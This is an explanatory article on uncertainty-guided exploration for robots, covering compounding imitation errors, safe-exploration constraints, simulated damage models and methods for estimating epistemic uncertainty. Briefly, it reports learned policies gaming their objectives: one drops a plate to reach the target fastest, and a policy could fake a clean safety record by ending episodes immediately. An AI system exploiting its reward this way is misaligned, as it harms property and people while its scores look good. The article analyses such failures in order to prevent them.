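# Uncertainty-guided exploration for robots: widening the training data without catastrophic failures

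## Why must a robot seek the unfamiliar, and what can go wrong?

Learned controllers are reliable only in situations that resemble their training data, and a robot at work soon meets others. Uncertainty-guided exploration widens the training data by sending the robot into situations where its learned model's predictions are uncertain, then training it on what happens there. However, a robot in an unfamiliar situation is also more likely to damage itself or its surroundings, or to injure someone. Research on this kind of exploration draws on machine learning and on control theory, the engineering discipline of keeping machines stable and within limits.

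A robot arm lifts cups off a kitchen counter and sets them in a dishwasher rack. Several times a second it receives a camera image and the angles of its own joints, and computes its next movement. The rule that chooses each movement from these observations is the arm's policy, nowadays usually a neural network. One run of the policy from a starting situation is a rollout. Some robots also have a dynamics model, which predicts the next state of the arm and cup from their current state and the action. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes this model as a function, next state = f(state, action, noise). Engineers may know part of the function from physics, while the robot learns the rest from data. The robot can use the model to simulate a rollout before it moves. The training distribution is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs.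 For example, upright mugs in daylight might appear thousands of times, a wine glass twice, and a cup lying on its side never.

A robot can learn a policy by trial and error or by imitating people. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes the first approach, reinforcement learning, in which the robot acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns the actions that bring the most reward over the long run. In behavior cloning, an operator steers the arm through the task by remote control, and a network learns to reproduce the operator's actions.

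### How a policy drifts away from its data

The operator's skill determines which states the arm reaches during demonstrations, while the policy's own actions determine them during a rollout. Suppose the policy closes the gripper a centimeter too far to the left. The operator never did that, so no demonstration shows a cup hanging crooked from the fingers, and the policy's next action is little better than a guess. That action can lead to an even less familiar state. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a misaligned grasp to illustrate how a small error produces observations absent from the training data. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch between training data and deployment covariate shift.

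Small risks add up quickly. Suppose the arm has a 1% chance of leaving the familiar states at each step, independently of earlier steps, and cannot return once it has left. The chance that it is still in familiar states after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 200 steps it is 13%. A policy with a risk of 0.1% per step raises the chance at 100 steps to about 90%, but after 1,000 steps it is back at 37%.

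*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) sets out the standard analysis. Let T be the number of steps in the task, its horizon, and let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in a state the expert would visit. Each bad step costs at most 1. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, and in the worst case every later step also goes wrong, for a cost of up to T. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most T × ε × T, or T²ε. Ross and Bagnell had proved this bound in earlier work and found a case that reaches it. For a policy that errs once in a thousand steps, the bound allows 10 bad steps in a 100-step task and 40 in a 200-step task.

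Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The policy first learns from ordinary demonstrations. Then it runs by itself, and the expert supplies the right action for each state it reached. The policy trains again on the old data plus these labeled states, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, the training data includes both crooked and clean grasps. The bound on the extra cost falls to roughly uTε, with ε now measured on the states the learner itself reaches. The factor u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a good operator can straighten a crooked cup in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the wrong action can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

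Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing video game whose track floats in space. A policy that learned only from a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help, because they were nearly all alike and rarely showed a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of data, the kart no longer fell off. The game automatically put a fallen kart back on the track, but a robot arm has no such reset after a failure.

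Researchers disagree about how fast errors grow. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behavior cloning can achieve linear growth without corrections if the expert is deterministic and a single network, used for all time steps, can represent that expert. The network must be trained with the logarithmic loss, which scores the probability that the policy assigned to the expert's action. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) argues that such guarantees require the policy to match the expert more closely than is possible when actions are continuous, as forces and angles are on robots. It proves that for smooth, deterministic imitators, error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves.

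Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behavior cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data spreads widely enough around the ideal path. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) achieved this by adding noise to the expert's actions in some demonstrations, so that the expert has to recover and the data includes those recoveries. In theory, this makes repeated rounds of correction unnecessary.

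*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of compounding errors most directly, using policies trained on demonstrations of screwing a leg onto a simulated table. The effect was marked with 100 demonstrations and modest with 200 or more. Some failures were unrelated to compounding errors. A policy that receives only the last two camera frames has no record of how long it has been lining up the leg, so it may continue until time runs out.

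A robot's surroundings can also put it in conditions its training data doesn't cover before the policy has made any mistake. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained policies that map camera images and a written or spoken instruction to robot actions. Modest changes to factors such as the camera's viewpoint or the robot's starting position cut the success rate from 95% to below 30%.

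### Three ways to widen the data

The simplest way to explore is to add random noise to the robot's actions. Most reinforcement learning software does this by default, drawing a new random push at every time step. This often works well in simulation, but on hardware the pushes largely cancel one another, so the robot shakes without moving far. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) moved a simulated arm with noise alone, running 100 episodes of 50 steps for each kind of noise. With independent noise, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm per episode. With correlated noise, in which each push resembles the ones before it, that average rose to between 47 and 61 cm. The most strongly correlated kind also reduced the jerkiness of the motion by a factor of 19.

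Jerky movement wears out machines. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) tested noise drawn independently at each step on a real tendon-driven robot neck. They had to stop early because the rapid changes in command were damaging the tendons and would have broken them. With smoother noise, the same robot learned its task in two hours.

Smoother noise is still random, though. Much of the time, random pushes produce movements the robot has already mastered, and they take no account of whether it is moving through open air or toward the edge of the counter. López and Cruz warn that strongly correlated noise can drive a robot into the boundaries of its workspace. Smoother noise also improved learning less than the distances suggest. It sped up a simple reaching task but made no significant difference to a task with a dexterous hand, and it never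 raised final success significantly above that of ordinary noise.

More human demonstrations are safer, since a competent person is in control, but they take a lot of labor. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, required more than 10,000 hours of robot trajectories. As with the kart, more of the same may add little. Deliberate variety helps if someone guesses the right kind. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) compared a VLA with a version further trained on varied scenes, including changes of camera view. When the camera's orientation changed, the extra training raised the success rate from 70% to 87%. The two versions performed almost identically under faults that the images did not reveal, such as a rotation of the coordinate frame in which the arm interprets its commands.

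The remaining option is for the robot to estimate how unsure its model is about each situation within reach, and to collect data where that uncertainty is high. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes a version with a human teacher, in which low confidence marks where the policy is likely to err and a correction would be useful. A robot can also enter such situations alone and learn from what happens. Either way, it spends less time on familiar situations, such as upright mugs in daylight.

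To learn from exploring, a robot needs to seek out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks with more data of the right kind. For example, an arm that has never held a paper cup has no basis for predicting how firm a grip will crush one. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more data does not reduce it. A wet cup released the same way each time sometimes slides left and sometimes right, and the robot can't predict which, however many times it tries. A robot that sought out both kinds of uncertainty alike could waste much of its time repeating trials like this one.

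The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) explains that a change of context can turn one into the other. If a sensor showed where the water sits on the cup, the model could learn part of what had seemed random. More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes cases in which no amount of data from the usual conditions helps, but a single sample from elsewhere resolves the uncertainty. The arm will not learn about paper cups from a million more ceramic mugs. This is perhaps the clearest argument for sending a robot somewhere new.

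### The exploration dilemma

The lack of data that makes an unfamiliar action informative also makes it dangerous, because the model is least able to predict harm where it has the most to learn. Suppose the arm comes to a thin-stemmed wine glass. Its dynamics model has almost no data on glass stems, so a squeeze would teach it a lot, but the model cannot predict whether the stem will snap. It can predict the result of squeezing a familiar mug well, but would learn little from doing so. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez therefore treat exploration and safety as conflicting aims, with a hard trade-off between them.

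*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known statement of this problem, which it calls safe exploration. In its example, an office cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but must be kept from "exploratory moves with very bad repercussions", such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper defines exploration as taking actions that do not seem ideal on present information but help the agent learn about its environment. Such actions are risky because the agent understands their consequences poorly. In a video game the worst outcome is a lost score, but a real robot can destroy itself or get into a state it cannot leave. Common exploration methods either choose actions at random or treat untried actions as if they will turn out well, and neither approach includes any way to avoid danger.

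Amodei and colleagues add that exploring coherently over a long period could do more harm than acting at random. This applies particularly to uncertainty-guided exploration, because it takes a robot arm into unfamiliar situations, while random jitter mostly leaves the arm near where it began.

Amodei and colleagues note that machine learning systems often perform badly outside their training distribution while reporting high confidence. A robot may therefore assign low uncertainty to a dangerous state.

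Some failures do so little damage that robots can learn from them, as in a 2017 experiment in which drones and toy cars learned from gentle crashes. To prevent more damaging failures, engineers often write a fixed rule. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter that abandons its learned policy and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, which is plausible for a helicopter over an empty field but much less so for a robot arm in a kitchen. The more general remedies they list include practicing in simulation, exploring freely within a region where even the worst action does limited harm, and allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. They also consider having the robot ask a person before each risky action, but a learning robot may take too many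 exploratory actions, or take them too fast, for anyone to judge.

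## What counts as catastrophic, and how is it written as a constraint?

A catastrophic failure causes damage to the robot, people or the surroundings that is impossible or too expensive to undo. For example, a robot arm practicing in a kitchen could crush someone's finger or start a fire. Most of its failures do no harm: the gripper misses a mug, and the arm tries again. Some take time and labor to fix, such as when a cup rolls behind the toaster and someone has to fetch it. An arm that had to avoid every failure would learn very little, so engineers have to decide which failures to rule out and write that decision in a form a learning algorithm can use.

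### Harmless, costly and irreversible failures

*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) measures how failures disrupted a small homemade arm's practice at moving a cube. One policy put the cube into a tray and another took it out, so each left the cube where the other needed it to start. Over 51 minutes of robot time, 19 of 47 attempts to place the cube failed. Eleven of those 19 ended sooner than a typical success, usually because the cube landed beside the tray. A retry straight after a failed placement worked about as often as placement attempts overall (8 of 13, against 28 of 47). Knocking the cube out of reach was much more disruptive, because practice stopped until a person put it back, which took 130 seconds in one case.

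*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation policies, grades recoverable failures by what the robot must do next. After a missed grasp, it may only need to repeat the action. If the object has shifted, the robot must adapt its movement. If the object is no longer usable as it lies, the robot must correct that before continuing. In the hardest cases, the failure has disturbed something outside the task that now blocks the way.

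How serious a failure is depends on where it happens. Someone can walk over and free a robot stuck in a laboratory corner, but a rover stuck in a crater on Mars is lost. Telrandhe and Sharma propose that the operator assign a penalty to each second of robot time, each unit of joint movement and each interruption of a person.

### Being able to get back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on the robot's ability to return to states it has left. Most exploration algorithms assume that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity, so that every mistake is temporary. Physical robots rarely satisfy this assumption. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to its landing pad. The paper's simulated Mars rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only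 up to 5 degrees, so it might never get back up a steep slope it had driven down.

Their requirement is returnability. Let the robot start at a home state s₀ and explore with one policy until someone recalls it at an unpredictable time T. It then switches to a return policy. The exploring policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy for which

P(the robot gets back to s₀ after the recall) ≥ δ.

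The probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about the terrain, so a single return policy has to work well enough across all the terrains the robot considers possible. Knowing that some way back exists is not enough if the robot can't tell whether it leads left or right.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a model of a Martian area measuring 2 km by 1 km. A rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. It had reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of the remaining uncertainty, by 3,214. A rover required to keep a 98% chance of return reduced it by 7,680. The safety requirement improved exploration because a trapped rover stops collecting useful data. Lowering the requirement to 70% increased the reduction to 35,975, but accepted up to a 30% chance of never getting home. At 100%, safe exploration was no longer possible. Moldovan and Abbeel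 also tried applying the 98% requirement to the average terrain model, ignoring the uncertainty around it. That rover did as badly as the one with no safety requirement.

A safety constraint needs to cover returnability as well as which states are safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) points out that a robot may safely reach a safe state where every available action is unsafe. Its method therefore also requires a route back that passes only through safe states.

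The failures that returnability prevents depend on what "state" includes. If the kitchen arm's state is only its joint positions, the arm can smash a glass, return to its resting pose and pass the test. If the state also includes objects such as the glass, smashing it fails the test, but so does cracking an egg for an omelette. A household robot therefore also needs an explicit measure of damage.

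### Three forms of constraint

A safety constraint is a limit on cost or on permitted states that must hold both during and after learning. The usual approach assigns a cost c to each action in each state, separate from the task reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of limiting these costs, and three of them show the main differences.

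The most popular is a budget on expected total cost. For an episode of T steps it reads

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many episodes and d is the budget. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning, consisting of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. Adding the cost and the budget makes it a constrained Markov decision process. The form is convenient because costs add up just as rewards do, so algorithms that enforce a cost budget can reuse much of the existing machinery. It suits quantities that a robot gradually uses up. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Even there an average can mislead, because a car that stays within its battery's capacity on average can still run flat on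 a particular trip.

Many versions also discount the future, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ with γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of what it would at the start. Discounting makes sense for money, but it is hard to justify for damage such as a broken wrist, which is no less serious when it happens later.

A limit on the probability of any violation looks at the whole episode:

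P(the robot enters an unsafe state at any step) ≤ q.

Limiting the risk at each step separately is weaker than limiting the risk of a violation at any step, because small risks can add up over a long episode. Limits on whole episodes are hard to solve directly, so most earlier work relies on approximations or extra assumptions, according to Wachi and colleagues. One approximation limits the expected number of violations, which is never smaller than the chance of at least one. If a policy averages at most 0.01 violations per episode, the chance of an episode containing any is at most 1%. But a policy with 50 violations in 1% of its episodes and none in the others also meets that 1% limit, even though it averages 0.5 violations per episode. The approximation is therefore safe but may reject acceptable policies.

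The strictest form must hold in every state the robot visits:

c_t ≤ m at every step t, with probability 1.

This forbids any single highly damaging event, but small amounts of damage can still accumulate. An arm that stays just below the limit on joint strain at every step may satisfy the constraint until the joint wears out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) instead cap the total damage in every episode. They prove that a policy based only on the current state is not enough for this, so the robot must also track how much of its damage allowance is left.

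Two imaginary arms illustrate the difference. One bumps the counter lightly in every episode, at a cost of 0.01. The other never bumps anything, but it destroys itself in one episode out of 100, at a cost of 1. Both arms have an average cost of 0.01 per episode.

| Behavior | Average cost of at most 0.01 per episode | Any damage in at most 1% of episodes | No single step costs more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
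| A light bump in every episode | Met | Broken | Met |
| Self-destruction in 1% of episodes | Met | Met | Broken |

The probability limit gives the wrong answer here because it counts a scratch and a total loss as equal violations. It works better if "unsafe" means only serious damage and q is far below 1%. The every-step limit gives the right answer, but enforcing it requires knowing an action's worst possible cost in advance, and the robot lacks that information in unfamiliar situations. Brunke and colleagues sort safety guarantees into three levels of strength and put expected-cost budgets in the weakest, together with penalties that only encourage safe behavior.

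### Small risks and clean records

The self-destructing arm has a 99% chance of surviving each episode, so its chance of surviving 1,000 independent episodes is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. It is more likely than not to be destroyed by episode 69. Yet its policy never exceeds the budget on expected cost. To keep the risk of losing the arm over all 1,000 episodes below 1%, the risk per episode would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

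Measuring the risk of violating a safety constraint can itself be dangerous. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train policies under a limit on the probability of violation, and estimate that probability from repeated rollouts of the current policy. If the true rate is 1%, a batch of 1,000 rollouts will contain about ten violations. They trained in simulation, where violations do no physical damage, then transferred the policies to a humanoid and a small drone.

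A record with no failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a clean record rules out only failure rates that would make this chance less than 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, those are rates above roughly 3/n. After 20 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After 300, it could still be about 1%, the rate that almost certainly destroys the arm within 1,000 episodes. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean episodes, or 208 days of nonstop practice at one minute per episode.

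*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of this bound that also handles records with failures. With it, one failure in 300 episodes raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The paper counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. If only safety violations counted, a policy could get a perfect record by ending every episode immediately.

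The bound requires independent episodes from an unchanging process. GS and colleagues can meet this requirement by resetting a simulator to a fresh random state before each episode. On a real arm, a loosening screw can raise the risk in every later episode. Learning is a more serious problem because each update changes the policy, and earlier episodes without a catastrophe only tested the old one. Uncertainty-guided exploration also sends the arm to places that earlier episodes did not cover, so 3/n is optimistic in this setting.

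### Who specifies the damage?

Every constraint above needs a cost for each action, but most simulators record only whether the robot completed its task. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds simulated damage to two widely used household simulators and builds 32 tasks around it, including shelving a cereal box next to wine bottles, picking up an egg, and pouring water near a laptop.

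Each object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses points through three kinds of damage. Mechanical damage comes from impact, crushing or pulling, thermal damage from temperatures outside an object's tolerated range, and fluid damage from contact with too much liquid. Only one of the two simulators can represent heat and liquids. The mechanical damage at each step is

damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0).

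The load is a weighted sum of the contact forces, with separate weights for forces along the object's acceleration, as in a collision, and forces across it, as in squeezing. The multiplier Λ determines how quickly damage builds up once the load exceeds the threshold. A wine glass has a threshold of 15 and a multiplier of 100, so a load of 16 destroys it in a single step. A coffee cup has a threshold of 150 and a multiplier of 1, so a load of 160 does 10 points of damage.

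Balaji and colleagues then tested GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA, without any further training. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, but without damage in only 8%. Any damage disqualifies a run, but average health in the microwave task was only 34, so the damage was not trivial. Failed attempts also caused damage. When GR00T had to move an object from the counter into the microwave, it succeeded in 20% of runs, all without damage, but average health across all runs was 29.

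To train safer policies, Balaji and colleagues subtracted the damage from the reward:

reward = task reward − w × (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage).

The weight w sets how much damage matters relative to the task. When the arm had to move a cup of water, a policy trained on a mix of safe and unsafe demonstrations always reached the goal, but only 20% of its runs were safe. Further training with the damage penalty raised that to 100%. For shelving the cereal box, it raised the share of safe runs from 13% to 33%. A policy trained from scratch to put down a plate, with only the task reward, learned to drop it because that was the quickest way to get it to the target, and almost none of its runs were safe. With the penalty added, more than 80% of runs were safe.

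These scores use the same damage model that supplied the training signal, so they would miss any harm the model leaves out. Balaji and colleagues ran a more independent test on a real arm, judging safety by visible breakage, spills and unsafe contact. They used imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning, and compared policies trained with and without damaging demonstrations. Over 20 trials each, filtering out those demonstrations cut the rate of unsafe behavior from 75% to 15%, while the share of completed tasks barely changed.

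A penalty is also weaker than a limit, because if w is too small, a policy can earn more reward by breaking things and finishing quickly. The policies learned from the penalty by causing damage in simulation, and a real arm that learned the same way would have to break real plates.

### Hazards that nobody wrote down

Users of the *OOPSIEVERSE* damage model must set its parameters by hand. The published settings for liquid damage cover the robot, a digital camera and a laptop. A bag of flour has settings for crushing but none for getting wet. The model tracks the health of objects and the robot, but not of people.

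Such gaps are hard to avoid. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe that safety constraints depend on the task and may be too complicated to write down or require too much computation, and that long-term requirements are hard to foresee. They therefore have the robot learn part of its constraints from data. GS and colleagues consider a gap that can arise when a company buys a trained policy without seeing how the supplier trained it. The supplier's cost function may leave out safety limits that matter to the buyer, and this omission may make the policy look better.

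A hazard missing from the cost function has a cost of zero. A policy can therefore meet an expected-cost budget, a probability limit and an every-step limit while causing that harm in every episode, and the monitoring data will show no problem. Drug trials that report no side effects raise the same difficulty, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing such evidence, advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked. If an arm's sensors record only collisions, 300 episodes without a recorded failure provide no evidence about whether water dripped into a power strip.

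Exploration makes this problem worse, because whoever writes the cost function thinks mainly of situations the robot usually meets, while an arm that seeks out uncertainty heads for unusual ones. Some protection works even in situations nobody foresaw. Brunke and colleagues note that limits on a robot's commands, such as how much force its motors may apply, are typically hard constraints. A cap on force and speed makes a collision with any object less harmful, including objects nobody thought to list. But it doesn't prevent harm that takes little force or speed, such as turning on a gas burner.

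## How can a robot measure what it does not know?

A safety constraint covers only the hazards that somebody listed, but an uncertainty estimate can mark a situation as unfamiliar even if nobody foresaw what might go wrong there. An exploring robot also uses the estimate to choose where to collect data. Both uses need a number that is high where the robot lacks data and low where it has plenty, and the outputs of an ordinary neural network don't provide one.

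### Confident far from the data

Suppose a network estimates the probability that an object is fragile. It computes a score for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts these probabilities only on the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that for ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence approaches 100% as the input moves away from the data in almost any direction.

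These networks divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores are linear functions of the input. A long enough straight line enters a region that extends forever, and from there the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to distance. With two answers, a gap of 2 gives the leading answer a probability of 88%. Ten times farther out, the gap is about 20 and the probability exceeds 99.9999%. The theorem does not apply directly to camera images, because their pixel values are bounded, but it shows that ordinary training does nothing to lower confidence where data is missing.

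Networks that predict quantities, such as how far a cup will slide, often have a second output for the variance of the prediction. At best, this output learns how noisy the training data is. For an unfamiliar object it is an extrapolation like any other output, and it may not even measure the noise. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the published code of a dynamics model for a four-legged robot. During training, the code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the true value y. If the network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, the average penalty is

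(μ − y)² + σ².

The network can always reduce this penalty by shrinking σ, so the optimal σ is zero however noisy the data is. On synthetic data with known noise, the predicted σ was 22 times too small. With a standard likelihood loss, which also penalizes distributions that are too narrow, the predicted σ was within 2% of the true noise level.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task, and their disagreement can be used to measure epistemic uncertainty. The classic way to build one is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a model would change if the robot had collected different data. The engineer draws n examples at random from the n recorded, putting each one back before the next draw. Some examples appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. The engineer trains one model on this resampled dataset, then repeats the procedure for each additional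 member. If the original data includes thousands of mugs but only two wine glasses, every member trains on plenty of mugs, while about one in seven trains on no wine glasses, so the members' predictions vary more for wine glasses.

Most practitioners skip the resampling. In a deep ensemble, every member trains on the full dataset but starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. Jain and Bates (2025) explain why this works in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They prove that the bootstrap gives the right epistemic uncertainty, given enough data and a model that can represent the truth. They then split the bootstrap's estimate into a part due to resampling and a part due to randomness in training. In their image and text classification experiments, training randomness usually contributed more, and deep ensembles captured that part.

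If each member predicts both a mean and a variance, the ensemble can separate noise from ignorance:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

Suppose five dynamics models each predict a mean and a variance for how far a cup will slide after the arm releases it. The average of the five variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the five means estimates epistemic uncertainty.

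| Object | Predicted slides (cm) | Average noise variance | Variance of the predictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ceramic mug | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.25 | 0.004 | 2.25 |
| Dry paper cup | 0.5, 1.0, 1.0, 3.0, 4.5 | 0.04 | 2.30 | 2.34 |

The totals are almost equal, so a robot that used only the total would rate the two cups about equally worth trying. But the models already make similar predictions for the wet mug, so another trial would mostly record another random slide. Their predictions for the paper cup differ, and a single trial would rule out several of them.

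*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard and reports that five members are common in practice. Five members need five times the training, memory and storage of one model, which is a serious drawback for a large VLA.

### Dropout at test time

Dropout began as a way to keep networks from relying too heavily on particular units. It switches off a random fraction of units at each training step, and normally all units are active after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off during use. The robot runs the same input through the network perhaps 50 times, with different units off each time, and treats the spread of the outputs as its uncertainty. This gives a single network some of the variety of an ensemble with little extra training. The 2017 experiment with drones and toy cars combined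 dropout with bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty of its collision predictions.

The spread of a dropout network's predictions may have little to do with how much data the robot has. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained models on points from a wavy curve with a gap in the middle. Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, which assign probabilities to possible weights, became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's spread stayed roughly constant. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network made large errors in a hole in the data, yet its variance there was no higher than elsewhere. Combining dropout networks started from different random weights gave more sensible results but required training several networks.

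*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies part of the reason by proving that copying the training dataset many times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The engineer chooses the fraction of units to switch off, and that fraction does not fall as evidence accumulates. Djupskås and colleagues tested only simple problems and don't reject the method outright, but they advise strong caution in interpreting its estimates.

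### Gaussian processes and the confidence band

A Gaussian process gives a prediction and an uncertainty that grows with distance from the data. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that states how strongly the values at two inputs should resemble each other. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the kernel's width. Identical inputs have a kernel value of 1, and distant ones a value near 0.

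Let X be the inputs the robot has tried, y the results, K the table of kernel values between all pairs of tried inputs, λ the variance of the measurement noise, and I the identity matrix. Before any data, assume that the mean is 0 everywhere. After the data, the mean and variance at a new input x are

μ(x) = k(x, X) (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(X, x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the results so far, with more weight on similar inputs. The variance starts at k(x, x), the uncertainty before any data, and the second term subtracts what the data explains. The confidence band is

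μ(x) ± βσ(x),

where β sets how cautious the band is. If the model's assumptions hold, β = 2 covers the true value at a single input about 95% of the time. Covering the true values at all inputs at once requires a larger β.

Suppose the arm has released a cup once, at one grip force, and measured a sideways drift of 1 in some convenient unit. With a kernel width of 1 and a noise term of 0.01, K + λI is just the number 1.01. At distance d from the tried force, the variance is therefore

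σ² = 1 − exp(−d²) / 1.01.

| Distance from the tried force | Mean | Variance | Band with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.79 to 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | −0.99 to 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | −1.99 to 2.01 |

At distance 3, the single trial has almost no influence. If the arm repeats the same trial 1,000 times, the variance at the tried force falls from 0.01 to 0.00001, but at distance 1 it falls only from 0.636 to 0.632. To learn about another grip force, the arm has to try forces closer to it.

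A weakness of the formula is that the variance does not depend on the results y, so even a very surprising measurement leaves the uncertainty unchanged unless the engineer also refits the kernel. The kernel's width is an assumption about how quickly the outcome changes with the input. With a width of 3 instead of 1, the variance at distance 3 would be 0.64 instead of 1.00. If the cup's behavior changes abruptly over that range of forces, the smaller variance understates the uncertainty.

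### Measuring distance inside a trained policy

Distances between camera images are harder to interpret than distances between grip forces, because moving a lamp can change every pixel without changing the task. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained VLA uses to represent images and text. Its kernel-variance heads apply the Gaussian process variance formula to these embeddings and leave the policy frozen.

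To set up a head, they run the policy once over observations from its training demonstrations and store the embeddings. They rescale the embeddings so that no single direction dominates, then factorize the matrix K + λI instead of inverting it directly. For a new observation, the head computes σ² from the distances between the observation's embedding and the stored ones. The head needs no gradient training and no record of whether the policy succeeded, because the variance formula doesn't use outcomes. A backbone head uses embeddings from the part of the VLA that combines images, instruction and joint state, while a decoder head uses embeddings from the part that produces actions.

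Keller and colleagues tested the heads on SmolVLA, a small VLA, using the ten simulated household tasks of LIBERO-10. They compared the heads with scores from two-policy ensembles. The best of these scores was velocity-field disagreement, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) introduced along with SAVE, a procedure for choosing new demonstrations. The rank correlation between a task's average uncertainty and its failure rate was 0.77 for the backbone head and 0.75 for both the decoder head and velocity-field disagreement.

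That test was easier than it looks because the policy started with demonstrations for only three of the ten tasks and almost always failed the other seven. Counting the demonstrations for each task was enough alone to give a correlation of 0.82. A robot facing a new task has no such count, so recognizing missing data is still useful. Predicting which starting positions within a task would lead to failure was much harder. After ten rounds of adding random demonstrations, the decoder head ranked a failure above a success about 61% of the time, against 55% for velocity-field disagreement and 50% for guessing. Much of the variation in outcomes was between runs from the same starting position, which no score computed beforehand could predict.

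The clearest advantage was speed. In each round of data collection, the backbone head took about one minute of GPU time to set up and score the candidates. Velocity-field disagreement took 44 minutes, mostly to fine-tune the second policy. Once the policies were ready, velocity-field disagreement took about 50 times as long as the backbone head to score 500 starting positions (38.8 minutes versus 0.8). The decoder head took 12 minutes per round and 8.9 minutes to score the 500 positions.

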